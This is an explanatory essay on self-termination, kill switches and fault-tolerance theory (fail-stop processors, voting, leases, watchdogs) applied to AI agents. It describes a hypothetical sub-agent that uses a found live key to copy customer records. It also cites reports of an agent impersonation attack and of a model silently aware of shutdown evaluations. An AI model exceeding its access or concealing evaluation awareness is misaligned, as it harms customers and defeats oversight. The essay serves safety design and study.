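# Automatic self-termination as a safety mechanism: what it can prevent, how it fails, and how it differs from a kill switch

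## What self-termination is and how it differs from a kill switch

Automatic self-termination is a safety mechanism in which a system, or part of it, stops running without an outside command because a condition it measures in itself has gone wrong. A kill switch lets someone outside the system halt it. Both come from industrial machinery and are now used in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services.

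Suppose a company gives an AI coding agent the job of upgrading the payments software in its online shop. The agent divides the work among four sub-agents, each with its own credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service). One sub-agent edits the code, one reads bug reports, one writes documentation, and one runs the tests with a key that opens only a test database. The tests fail because they lack realistic data. The test sub-agent finds a key to the live customer database in an old configuration file, uses it, and starts copying customer records into the test database. Nobody at the company asked it to do this. The records are copied whether the sub-agent made an error or followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a file.

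Each sub-agent is a subprocess, a running part of a larger system that one can stop separately. Stopping this one involves five roles:

- who detects: the person or device that picks up the copying, and the evidence they have for it
- who decides: the judgment or preset rule that turns the observation into a stop (in an automatic stop, the measured condition that sets it off is the trigger)
- who cuts: whatever actually ends the process or takes away its access
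- how much the stop cuts: a single action, one sub-agent, all four, or the company's whole cloud account
- who may restart, and on what conditions

The list overlaps with a scheme in *The Law of Stop*, where the legal scholar Perez (2026) asks what kind of stop is technically possible, who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. Restarting deserves its own role because Perez finds that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect it.

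People can detect a hazard without deciding to stop it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Surveillance video, as Perez recounts, shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The party that decides on a shutdown can also be different from the one that carries it out. Perez cites a case documented by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

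### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the process that misbehaves stops itself. The test sub-agent compares its actions with its task, finds that it has opened a database it should not have opened, and exits. This doesn't require a signal over a network or a person who is awake to intervene. But whatever led the sub-agent to use the live key may also lead it to classify the copying as part of its task.

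In 2016, Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, said that a program able to detect that it was going wrong and stop itself would be better than a kill switch, but that building one was "a really enormous scientific challenge". His remarks, which appear in New Rising Media's *Google and Oxford University Are Developing a "Kill-Switch" for Unruly AI*, were about research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) at Oxford, that research would let human or automatic overseers interrupt a learning agent repeatedly and safely. Sharkey also called the ability to switch a system off instantly paramount, because a learning system can always find shortcuts that cut out the operator.

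For an agent built on a language model, "stops itself" is also ambiguous, because the model only produces text. Perez points out that when a model tries to send an email, it outputs a request, and a separate, conventional program with access to the account sends the email. If the model writes that it is stopping, nothing stops until the program around it ends the session and gives up its credentials. This separation also makes it easier to stop the agent from outside, because revoking a credential or cutting a connection acts on the program, whatever the model writes.

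A supervisor on the same machine puts the detector outside the misbehaving process. The simplest kind is a watchdog timer, a separate clock that the process must reset at set intervals. If the process hangs, the clock runs out and the timer resets the process or cuts it off. The reset signal is a kind of heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence counts as failure. Because watchdog timers detect missing signals, a timer alone would not stop the test sub-agent, which would keep reporting on time while it copied records. Other supervisors check behaviour instead. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a "limiting device" on industrial robots that stops all motion beyond a set space and operates independently of the robot's control program.

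Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, proposed a far more ambitious supervisor. A layer called the ethical core runs beneath the virtual machine (the simulated computer) that contains the AI. The core periodically copies the running AI and connects the copy to a simulated world, where it faces a task with an ethical difficulty and a known right answer, while the original keeps working. If the copy passes, the core discards it. If the copy fails, the core freezes the original too, and a minimal shutdown program takes over the sensors and motors and brings the machine to an orderly state so that it can be powered off. The design has no outside button, and the AI cannot control the layer that stops it.

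Arnold and Scheutz object that even a button no AI can disable does nothing until someone detects a violation, and that the proposals they criticise leave open how that would happen. This seems right, but the core has a detection problem too, because its test means little if the copy can tell that it is in a simulation. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge this, and recent models make it a real concern. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, cite audits that found Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was aware of being evaluated in shutdown scenarios without saying so.

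The core is external to the AI but part of the machine, so when it triggers a shutdown, the machine has shut itself down even though the AI was stopped by an external control. Both this arrangement and the first count as self-termination of the larger system, because no command comes from outside it.

With a kill switch, someone outside the process decides whether to stop it. Lee and colleagues define a kill switch as an ability to halt a process that belongs to the environment in which the process runs, not to the process itself. In the example, the company's security staff or its cloud provider might spot odd traffic on the live database and revoke the key. This works however badly the sub-agent has gone wrong, but it requires an outsider to see the traffic, connect it with the right key and be willing to act. Proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July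 2026, must specify who that outsider is.

| | Sub-agent ends itself | Supervisor on the same machine | Kill switch in other hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Its own check | A timer, limit or monitor outside the sub-agent | Security staff, the cloud provider or a victim |
| Decides | The sub-agent | Usually a preset rule | A person or organisation |
| Cuts | The program that runs it | The supervisor | Whoever controls the key, account or connection |
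| How much | Usually one sub-agent | From one action to everything on the machine | From one key to the whole account |
| May restart | Often the lead agent | The supervisor's rule, or the user | The holder of the switch |

The bottom row is easy to overlook. If the test sub-agent exits without explanation, the lead agent still has an unfinished task and may start a replacement with the same instructions, and that replacement could find the same configuration file.

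### Mixtures

Many real mechanisms do not fit into a single column. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change and command. Its auto mode is an alternative in which a second model, the classifier, reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the task or that target infrastructure it does not recognise as trusted, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Either rule should stop the test sub-agent when it tries to access the live database. Willison noted that the classifier appeared to be another Claude model, so the check could fail if both models share a blind spot.

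The classifier blocks a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced the change for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, explains that Claude looks for another route after a block, so the blocked sub-agent is still running and still has its task. The whole run stops later, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to the guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*. The automatic mode then pauses, and the user has to approve each action again. The guide also describes a review of each sub-agent's full history once it finishes, which adds a warning if something looks wrong. This review can detect a problem, but it comes too late to stop the records from being moved.

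A machine with a dead man's control runs only while a person holds the control, so it stops if the person faints as well as if they choose to let go. OSHA's version for robots is the "enabling device". The US robot-safety standard requires one with three positions, so that the robot stops if the person either lets go or squeezes hard.

Lee and colleagues tested a hybrid of self-termination and a kill switch. They planted text in web pages intended to make a malicious agent halt. An outsider decides that the agent should stop, but the agent has to stop itself. This can fail because the text never reaches the agent or because the agent reads it and carries on. The researchers made sure the text reached the agent, so they measured only the second kind of failure. Even then, halting was probabilistic, and its likelihood varied widely between models.

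### Missed trips, false trips and safe states

A missed trip is a failure to stop when something is wrong, and a false trip is a stop when nothing is. A mechanism that stops everything never misses, so a count of successful stops means little without a count of false trips. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested their planted text against agents on 250 legitimate tasks, and found that every version stopped legitimate agents too.

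Designers usually have to trade one error against the other. In another of Perez's cases, Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Needless interruptions also tempt people to disable the safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that some developers skip Claude Code's permission checks altogether.

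A stop also has to leave the system in a safe state, the condition its designers want it to be in after it stops. Being without power is not always safe. OSHA warns that a hydraulic robot arm can drop on a worker when it loses pressure. A running chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reacting material, and Perez notes that an abrupt halt may release them all at once.

Machine builders handle this with three stop categories from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* give them in nearly the same terms:

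- Category 0 removes power immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

An emergency stop may use only category 0 or category 1, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*.

The categories apply loosely to software. A category 0 stop of the test sub-agent would kill the process and revoke its keys at once, perhaps halfway through a change to the test database. In a category 1 stop, a supervisor would first let the sub-agent complete or reverse that change, but records could leak for a few more seconds. A category 2 stop would freeze the sub-agent with its memory and keys intact. That would help investigators, but anyone able to unfreeze the process would have a running sub-agent with a working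 key to the customer database.

### What a stop leaves behind

Ending a process stops it from issuing new instructions but doesn't cancel those that other machines have already accepted. The customer records remain in the test database, where every developer with a test key can read them. If the sub-agent also set up a nightly copying job, the cloud provider's scheduler will still run it tonight. And if the sub-agent wrote the live key into a log file or passed it to another sub-agent, the key will keep working until someone replaces it. Perez makes the general point that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

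Some effects continue after an agent is halted. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. After the agent was halted, the plants would still be down and would take days to regain capacity. A stop may also take effect only on the victim's side, as when the software host Hugging Face halted an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

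How much damage a stop comes too late to prevent depends heavily on the detection delay, the time between the start of a fault or breach and its detection. If the test sub-agent copies two hundred records a second to the wrong place and the monitor takes a minute to react, twelve thousand records will have been copied before the process ends. Only a stop that comes before the first record is copied avoids the loss entirely. The fail-stop processor applies this standard to computers: it is designed to halt on any internal fault before the fault has a visible effect.

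## Theory: halting before a fault takes effect

A faulty computer that keeps running may send out wrong results or overwrite the data another machine would need to take over its work. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building reliable systems from fail-stop processors, which stop before doing either. They claimed only that real hardware could behave like this "with high probability".

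Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), defined the fail-stop processor by three properties:

- Halt on failure: the processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- Failure status: any other processor can detect that it has failed and therefore halted.
- Stable storage: a set part of its storage survives every failure intact, and other processors can always read it. Everything else in its memory disappears.

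Halting contains the damage, and the other two properties let another machine finish the work. In the online shop, the test sub-agent would have to halt before the first customer record reached the test database. The lead agent would have to be able to detect the halt, and a log of the finished tests would have to survive where a replacement could read it.

Sabel and Marzullo (1994) point out that nobody can implement the fail-stop model in an asynchronous system, where messages may take any length of time, because nobody can reliably detect a crash there. Schneider's design avoids this problem by assuming synchronised clocks and a known limit on delivery time.

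### Building one from ordinary computers

Schneider wrote that most real processors are not even good approximations of a fail-stop processor. His construction makes a group of ordinary computers behave like a fail-stop processor, provided that no more than k of them fail. In the group, k + 1 computers each run a copy of the program, and another 2k + 1 each keep a copy of the stable storage. To cover one fault, two computers run the program and three store its results.

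When the program needs to save a result, the group goes through these steps:

1. Each program computer sends the storage computers a request to write the result, stamped with the time.
2. The storage computers run a protocol that gives all the healthy ones the same set of requests. Without it, a faulty program computer could send different values to different storage computers. The problem is known as Byzantine agreement, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.
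3. Each storage computer waits for a fixed time, long enough for the requests of all the healthy program computers to arrive.
4. If it then holds exactly one request from every program computer, and all of them match, it writes the result.
5. If not, it marks the processor as failed, accepts no more writes from it and sends every program computer a message to halt.

The program needs only k + 1 copies because they just have to reveal a fault. With at most k failures, at least one copy is healthy, and its request will differ from a wrong one. The storage needs 2k + 1 copies so that a majority can still supply the right value after k failures. A healthy program computer obeys a halt message only if k + 1 storage computers send it, so k faulty storage computers can't cause a false trip.

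A faulty program computer may keep running despite the message. This does no harm, because its work can reach other machines only through the stable storage, which no longer accepts its writes. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the faulty computer halting itself. An AI agent would have a comparable boundary only if all its file changes, network requests and uses of credentials passed through a gate outside its control.

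The guarantee holds only for up to k faults. If all k + 1 program computers fail in the same way, they send matching wrong requests, and the storage computers write the wrong result. Schneider's definition allows the group to behave arbitrarily in this case. A larger k makes such a failure less likely, but no finite amount of hardware rules it out, because enough faults could disable every means of detecting errors.

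Schneider thought his design might be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications. By his formula, an application that needs ten processors and must survive one fault requires 25 computers. The ten processors and a spare take two computers each, and storage takes three more, if each of those three can serve all eleven processors. The main alternative is to run each program on three computers and take the majority result. That requires 30 computers, but a single fault then causes no halt or delay.

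When one program computer fails, the healthy ones in its group halt too. Schneider proposed running diagnostics on all of them and returning those that pass to a common pool, so that a computer can restart only after it passes.

The count of k faults is useful only if the computers fail independently. Schneider assumed that they do because they are separate machines. But they all run the same program, so a programming error produces the same wrong request on each one, and comparing the requests doesn't reveal it. Identical software can also make all the computers stop at once, as happened to both guidance units on the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

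Copies of an AI agent share this weakness, because an instruction planted in a file may mislead all of them. Schneider's comparison also requires healthy copies to produce identical requests, but two runs of a language model often word the same command differently, so an exact comparison would keep halting healthy agents. A looser comparison would have to judge whether two different commands are equivalent, and it could get that wrong.

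### Why a component cannot certify its own soundness

If k is zero, Schneider's construction has one program computer and one storage computer. The storage computer has no other request to compare with the program computer's, so it writes whatever it receives.

The same difficulty affects any component that tests itself. Suppose a component reports that it is sound whenever its self-test passes. A fault might damage the part that does the work, the self-test, or the code that acts on the result. If the fault can cause arbitrary behaviour, the component could send exactly the report that a healthy one would. Anyone who sees only the report can't tell whether the component is faulty. Adding another self-test inside the component doesn't solve this, because the same fault may reach that test.

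Self-tests are still useful. A checksum (a short number computed from a block of data) reveals corrupted memory as long as the processor that computes it is intact. A passed self-test supports only the conclusion that the component is sound if its tester is.

*Error Recovery in Multicomputers Using Global Checkpoints* (Tamir and Séquin, 1984) describes a machine in which each node contains duplicate circuits and a comparator that signals an error when their outputs differ. Error detection then depends on the comparator, so the paper specifies one that tests itself. The comparator is much simpler than the node it guards, so its possible faults are easier to list and test for.

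An agent built on a language model has no such small part to rely on when it reviews its own work. If a planted instruction misled the model, that instruction is probably still in the text the model reads during the review.

### Fail-fast modules

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray of Tandem Computers, which sold fault-tolerant machines to businesses, described the fail-fast module. It is similar to the fail-stop processor but cheaper, and either works properly or stops. In software, programmers get this behaviour by making each process routinely check its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. If a check finds an error, the process signals a failure and stops.

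In Gray's design, processes share no memory and communicate only by messages, which limits how an error can spread. If a module stops without signalling, a missing heartbeat (Gray's "I AM ALIVE" message) or an expired watchdog timer reveals the failure. A spare should then take over within seconds.

This guarantee is weaker than Schneider's. Defensive checks find only the kinds of error the programmer anticipated, and Gray asked for a short detection delay, whereas Schneider required that no effect of a fault get out. In return, two copies of each module are usually enough.

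Gray's failure statistics, which covered more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months, show how well this worked. He estimated that about 50,000 hardware faults occurred in that time, and fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. After he excluded early faults in new products and failures of unduplicated discs, 107 outages remained. System administration caused 42% of them, software 25% and hardware 18%. In some of the administration cases, a maintenance worker had typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module. A fail-fast module that carries out a wrong command still passes its own checks, so it does not stop.

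Gray also conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are transient. They depend on a rare coincidence of timing or load, so the same operation will usually succeed after a restart. Little is lost by stopping, because the spare can try again. This reasoning doesn't apply to the test sub-agent, whose replacement could find the same key again.

### The timing condition

Any stop that follows a fault has to win a race. After the detection delay, the system still needs time to decide and time to cut the process off. The stop prevents all outside harm only if

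detection delay + decision time + cut-off time < time to the first outside effect

Suppose a monitor checks an agent every 10 seconds, takes 3 seconds to evaluate each check and takes 1 second to cut the agent off. The agent sends one request to an outside service every 2 seconds. In the worst case, the fault begins just after a check, so 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 seconds pass before the agent is cut off, and it can send up to seven requests in that time. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, the average delay is 9 seconds, during which the agent sends four or five requests.

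Checking more often helps only up to a point. Even if the monitor checked continuously, the evaluation and the cut would still take 4 seconds, long enough for two requests to go out. A much faster monitor could still be too late, because the first bad request may go out the moment the fault begins.

The calculation also assumes that the first check after the fault detects it. If each check detects the fault only half the time, detection takes one extra check on average, which adds 10 seconds and five requests. There is also no longer a fixed upper limit on the delay or the number of requests.

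Physical plants often have more time to halt before a fault takes effect. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a storage tank with a separate shutdown system to prevent overfilling. The liquid takes time to rise from the level that triggers the shutdown to the top of the tank, so if the valve closes slowly, the designer can set the trigger lower. A request to a web service has no such margin unless the designer creates one.

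### Holding outputs until the check passes

The designer can create that margin by putting a gate between the agent and the outside world. The gate holds each request until a check that covers it has passed, and discards it if the check fails. If the check catches a bad request, that request never leaves, however slow the monitor is. The one second it takes to cut the agent off no longer matters either, because the agent can send nothing while it waits.

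The drawback is that requests wait an average of 8 seconds. A request made just before a check waits 3 seconds for the evaluation, and one made just after a check waits 13. If the agent can keep working in the meantime, it still sends one request every 2 seconds, but each arrives later.

Many agents have to read the reply to one request before they can write the next, so the delays add up. If the gate runs a check every 10 seconds, such an agent gets only one request through per check, and a job of 100 requests that used to take a little over 3 minutes takes almost 17. If the gate evaluates each request as soon as it arrives, each step takes 5 seconds instead of 2, and the job takes a little over 8 minutes. Claude Code's classifier evaluates requests on arrival.

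Schneider's storage computers are a gate of this kind because they hold every write until they have compared the copies. Tamir and Séquin's machine, which consisted of many connected nodes and ran long calculations such as weather forecasts, held only some messages. Nodes forwarded ordinary data at once, sometimes before the whole message had arrived, and checked the links for errors later. If they found an error, the entire machine returned to its last saved state and could lose up to an hour of work. But a node had to verify each message that controlled saving and recovery before passing it on.

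Late checks were acceptable for the ordinary data because the machine released no results until the job ended, so it could undo everything that had happened inside it. An agent gets the same benefit if it works on a private copy of the code and publishes its changes only after a review, but not if it sends emails as it works.

A gate prevents only the harm that would occur between the start of a fault and its detection. If the check misses the fault, the gate releases the bad request after the delay, and how often that happens depends on the check's reliability.

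### The arithmetic of missed trips

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for oil platforms and chemical plants express the risk of a missed trip as a probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand define this as the average probability that the system cannot respond when a dangerous condition occurs. It also equals the share of time the system is unable to respond. Much of that time comes from hidden failures. A shutdown valve that has jammed open looks the same as a working one until someone tests it or an emergency occurs.

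Suppose a device develops hidden failures at a rate of λ per hour and someone tests it every τ hours. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λτ. On average the failure comes halfway through the interval and the device is not working for the other half, so the probability of failure on demand is about λτ/2. With one failure per million hours and a yearly test, that is 0.44%.

A shutdown system needs a sensor to detect the danger, a logic unit to decide whether to act, and a valve to cut the flow. If any of them fails, the system fails, so engineers add the three failure probabilities to estimate the system's. Adding a second sensor doesn't help if the valve jams. Similarly, a better monitor for an AI agent doesn't help if revoking the agent's key doesn't work.

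Halving the test interval halves the probability, just as halving the failure rate does. A device's own diagnostics also help by revealing some hidden failures. The formulas from the safety standard IEC 61508, set out in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), count known and hidden failures separately, because a known failure lasts only until someone repairs it, while a hidden one lasts until the next test.

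In a 1-out-of-2 voting arrangement, either of two redundant devices can trigger the stop, so the system fails to stop only if both have failed. For independent devices, the probability of this is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.0026%. This is a third higher than the square of the single-device probability, 0.44%, because both devices' chances of having failed are highest at the same time, late in the interval between tests.

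A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent protections at once, such as a technician who miscalibrates both sensors. Engineers usually allow for it with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a device's failures that come from a shared cause. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives the result for two devices as

4/3 × (single-device probability)² + β × (single-device probability)

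If β is 10%, the shared part is 0.044% and the total is about 0.046%. The second device cuts the risk roughly tenfold, whereas full independence would cut it about 170-fold. Adding more devices would barely help, because in this model a shared cause disables all of them.

Until 2015 the oil and gas industry had few measurements of β and relied mostly on expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. For shutdown valves, 68 of 279 hidden dangerous failures belonged to a common-cause event. They recommended values of β between 11% and 20% for different kinds of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. For shutdown valves β rose from 5% to 12%, which more than doubles the calculated risk for a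 pair of the devices described above. The results varied a lot between installations, so even a measured β is a rough guide to any one site.

### A thousand copies with the same fault

For a check on an AI agent, the corresponding figure is its miss rate, the share of faults it fails to catch. A low miss rate offers less protection when many copies of the agent run at once. Suppose 1,000 copies meet the same fault, perhaps because they read the same poisoned web page, and the check on each copy independently misses the fault 0.1% of the time. The chance that every check catches it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one check misses it is about 63%.

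A second check on each copy would almost eliminate the risk if it were fully independent of the first. Both checks would then miss one copy in a million, and the chance of at least one escape would be 0.1%. If the checks share a tenth of their misses, both miss about one copy in 10,000, and the chance of at least one escape is about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher. Two monitors built on the same language model could easily share more than a tenth of their misses.

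These figures assume that misses are independent across copies. If the copies and their checks are identical, the checks may come closer to catching either every copy or none. With one check per copy, there is then a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 copies escape, and otherwise none do. The average number of escapes is one in both cases. The independent case is much worse if one escaped copy can do all the damage, for example by publishing a key, while the identical case is worse if a team could contain one escaped copy but not a thousand.

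A miss rate measured on ordinary faults is weak evidence of how the check will perform against an attacker. Valves jam at random, but an attacker can try different wordings until one gets past the check and then use it on every copy of the system.

### False trips

Small error rates add up for false trips too. If a monitor checks 1,000 processes every 10 seconds, it makes 8.64 million checks a day. With one false alarm per million checks, it needlessly stops about nine processes a day. This is only about one stop every four months for each process, but the staff who look after all of them deal with one every few hours. If a real fault occurs once a year, they will see more than 3,000 false trips for each real one.

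Some false trips come from broken detectors, and others from harmless events that resemble the dangerous one. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of fire detectors that react to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. Similarly, a database monitor might be unable to distinguish an approved migration to a new server from theft.

Voting rules set how many devices must signal before the system stops, and they trade false trips against missed trips. When either of two devices can trigger a stop, the rate of false trips roughly doubles because either can trigger a false one, as Ye (2020) shows in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. If both must signal, false trips become rare, but one dead device is enough to cause a missed trip. If any two of three must signal, the system tolerates one error of either kind, and most of the remaining risk comes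 from common causes, which make several devices fail at once.

The table applies this to the 1,000 copies, with a 0.1% miss rate and one false alarm per million for each check. It assumes that the checks on a copy share a tenth of their misses and a tenth of their false alarms.

| Checks on each copy | Chance that at least one copy escapes | Needless stops per day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | about 9 |
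| Two, either can stop the copy | about 10% | about 16 |
| Two, both must agree | about 85% | about 1 |
| Three, any two must agree | about 10% | about 1 |

Three checks with a majority vote do well on both measures but use three times the resources of one. They don't reduce the chance of an escape below about 10%, because the checks still miss some of the same faults. Lowering it further requires checks that fail for different reasons, such as a language model that reads the agent's commands and a fixed limit on how many records any key may copy.

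The standard IEC 61508 classes a false trip as a safe failure because it normally leaves the plant in its safe state. This reasoning holds only where stopping is harmless. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and note that shutting down and restarting a plant stresses equipment and creates other hazards.

Ye warns that false trips also lead to missed trips when operators lose trust in a protection and bypass it. A bypassed check misses every fault, so if staff switch off a check with a 0.1% miss rate for 15 minutes a day, its average miss rate rises to about 1.1%.

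## Theory: knowing that a silent process has stopped

A process can safely take over another's work only if it knows that the other has stopped. Suppose the lead agent in the online shop no longer receives heartbeats from the test sub-agent. The sub-agent may have exited, it may be running very slowly, or a network fault may have cut it off while it keeps changing the test database. The lead agent can't tell which of these has happened from the missing heartbeats alone. If it starts a replacement immediately, two sub-agents may write to the same database, but if it waits for proof that the first has stopped, it may wait forever.

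A fail-stop processor avoids the problem by definition, since other processors can detect its halt. Ordinary processes offer no such guarantee.

### What silence can prove

In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied a simple form of agreement in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and the healthy ones must settle on the same value. Database machines face this problem when they must all save a transaction or all discard it. The system is asynchronous, with no limit on delays, and the processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use time-outs. They also have no other way of detecting that a process has stopped.

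"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" proves that no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if a single process may stop without warning. This holds even when the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that any such procedure has a starting point from which both outcomes are still possible. The second shows that from any undecided state, and for any message awaiting delivery, some order of events delivers that message and leaves the system undecided again. Repeating the second step gives a schedule that delivers every message but never produces a decision. This can happen even if no process dies, because the procedure can't wait indefinitely for a late process that may be dead.

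Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of solving the problem in practice. Real systems can make assumptions about timing, or accept a procedure that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty. The paper also gives a procedure that always works if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies while it runs.

Eleven years later, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg asked how much information about failures would be enough. They gave each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every crashed process, and accuracy limits how often it may suspect a healthy one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

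Most detectors use time-outs. In the version Chandra and Toueg describe, the detector adds a process to its list of suspects if the process's heartbeat is late. If the heartbeat then arrives, the detector takes the process off the list and allows it more time in future. If delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one, the false suspicions will end. In a fully asynchronous system, they may go on forever.

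Chandra and Toueg proved that processes can reach agreement even with a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes. A majority of the processes must be healthy. From some moment on, each crashed process must be suspected by some healthy process, and there must be one particular healthy process that no healthy process suspects. If the detector doesn't meet these conditions, the processes may never decide, but they will not decide on different values. A false suspicion can only delay agreement, because the suspected process remains a full member of the group.

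Isis, a toolkit for building distributed programs, instead removed a suspected process from every group it belonged to. This in effect forced the process to crash, so every suspicion appeared correct to the programs built on Isis. But a time-out that was too short forced a working process to crash, and enough of these false trips could shut down the whole system. The version of Isis current at the time therefore used time-outs of more than 10 seconds, whereas Chandra and Toueg could set theirs close to the average delay.

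Forcing suspected processes to crash doesn't remove the impossibility, though. Chandra and Toueg cite a proof that processes in an asynchronous system still can't always agree on which of them belong to the group, so practical designs have to assume something about timing.

### Leases

A lease is permission to act that expires at a set time unless renewed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a 10-second lease could use its copy without asking the server again. Anyone who wanted to change the file had to wait until the workstation agreed or the lease ran out.

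The same method can ensure that only one sub-agent at a time writes to the test database:

1. The sub-agent notes the time on its own clock and asks the lead agent for the lease.
2. The lead agent grants it for 10 seconds and starts a countdown.
3. The sub-agent works, and asks for a renewal before its time runs out.
4. If no renewal arrives, the sub-agent stops itself before the 10 seconds are over.
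5. The lead agent waits for its own countdown to end, and only then gives the lease to a replacement.

Neither side has to send a message at expiry, so the handover works even if the network is down. The lead agent gets no information about why the sub-agent went silent, but the handover doesn't require any.

The two clocks don't have to show the same time, but they must run at nearly the same rate. Gray and Cheriton's minimum requirement is a known limit on drift. If each clock may run fast or slow by a fraction ρ, the worst case combines a slow clock at the holder with a fast one at the grantor. The holder is then safe if

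holder's term ≤ grantor's term × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With a drift of up to 1%, the holder of a 10-second lease must stop when its own clock has counted 9.8 seconds, an allowance of about 2%. *The Redlock Algorithm*, antirez's description of a lease scheme for the Redis database, gives 1% to 2% as a typical allowance.

A holder that starts counting when the grant arrives, rather than when it sends its request, must also subtract the time the grant took to reach it. Gray and Cheriton did this in their calculations. Clock errors in the other direction, where the holder's clock runs fast or the grantor's runs slow, only waste some of the lease. A grantor that crashes and loses its records can recover safely by waiting for the longest term it ever granted before it allows anyone else access.

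A short lease limits how long others must wait if its holder stops, but it must be renewed more often. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis of file use on one system, a 10-second term removed about 90% of the traffic needed to keep copies consistent. Total server load was within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired.

### A holder that freezes

All of this assumes that the holder is running when its lease ends. Suppose it isn't:

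| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The test sub-agent receives a 10-second lease. |
| 1 s | It checks its clock, finds more than 8 seconds left and prepares to write. Before the write goes out, the process freezes. |
| 10 s | The lease expires. |
| 11 s | A replacement receives the lease and starts writing. |
| 16 s | The first sub-agent wakes after 15 seconds and sends the write it had prepared. The database now has two writers. |

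*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) lists ordinary reasons for such a freeze. Many programming languages occasionally pause a program to reclaim unused memory, and some of these pauses have lasted several minutes. A process may also wait for a slow disc or a busy processor, or someone may suspend it by accident. The database HBase used to have this fault.

The frozen sub-agent can't shut itself down, because the code that checks for expiry is frozen too. When the sub-agent resumes, the next instruction it runs is the write. The programmer could add another clock check just before the write, but the process could freeze between that check and the write. Adding more checks shortens this gap but can't eliminate it.

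A write from a sub-agent can arrive after the sub-agent has stopped, even if it stopped on time. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. With that delay, a write sent at 9 seconds could arrive at about 99 seconds, long after the replacement had started.

### A watchdog that keeps counting

A hardware watchdog timer runs on its own circuit, so it keeps counting while the software is frozen. In the example, the sub-agent's computer could start a 9.8-second watchdog just before it requests the lease. At 9.8 seconds the watchdog resets the computer, which erases the prepared write from memory, so the old sub-agent is no longer running when its replacement starts at 11 seconds.

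In *Perfect failure detection in timed asynchronous systems*, Fetzer (2003) used watchdogs to build a detector that can correctly decide whether a computer has crashed. He assumed that each computer has a watchdog and can measure time intervals with a known maximum error. An earlier version, *Enforcing Perfect Failure Detection*, describes a working system made from off-the-shelf software and hardware. In *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, Cristian and Fetzer (1999) measured clock drift and delays on real machines, and found that a model in which computers can measure time intervals this way adequately described a network of workstations.

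A detector like this becomes accurate by ensuring that the computers it suspects of crashing do crash. If the other computers wait until a silent computer's watchdog must have fired, they can safely treat it as crashed, whatever caused the silence. As in Isis, the drawback is that a healthy computer also crashes if it loses contact for too long.

A watchdog can't stop a write that is already in the network. If the network may hold packets for 90 seconds, the replacement would have to wait at least that long after the reset, and nobody can guarantee that 90 seconds is the maximum delay.

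### A resource that rejects expired permissions

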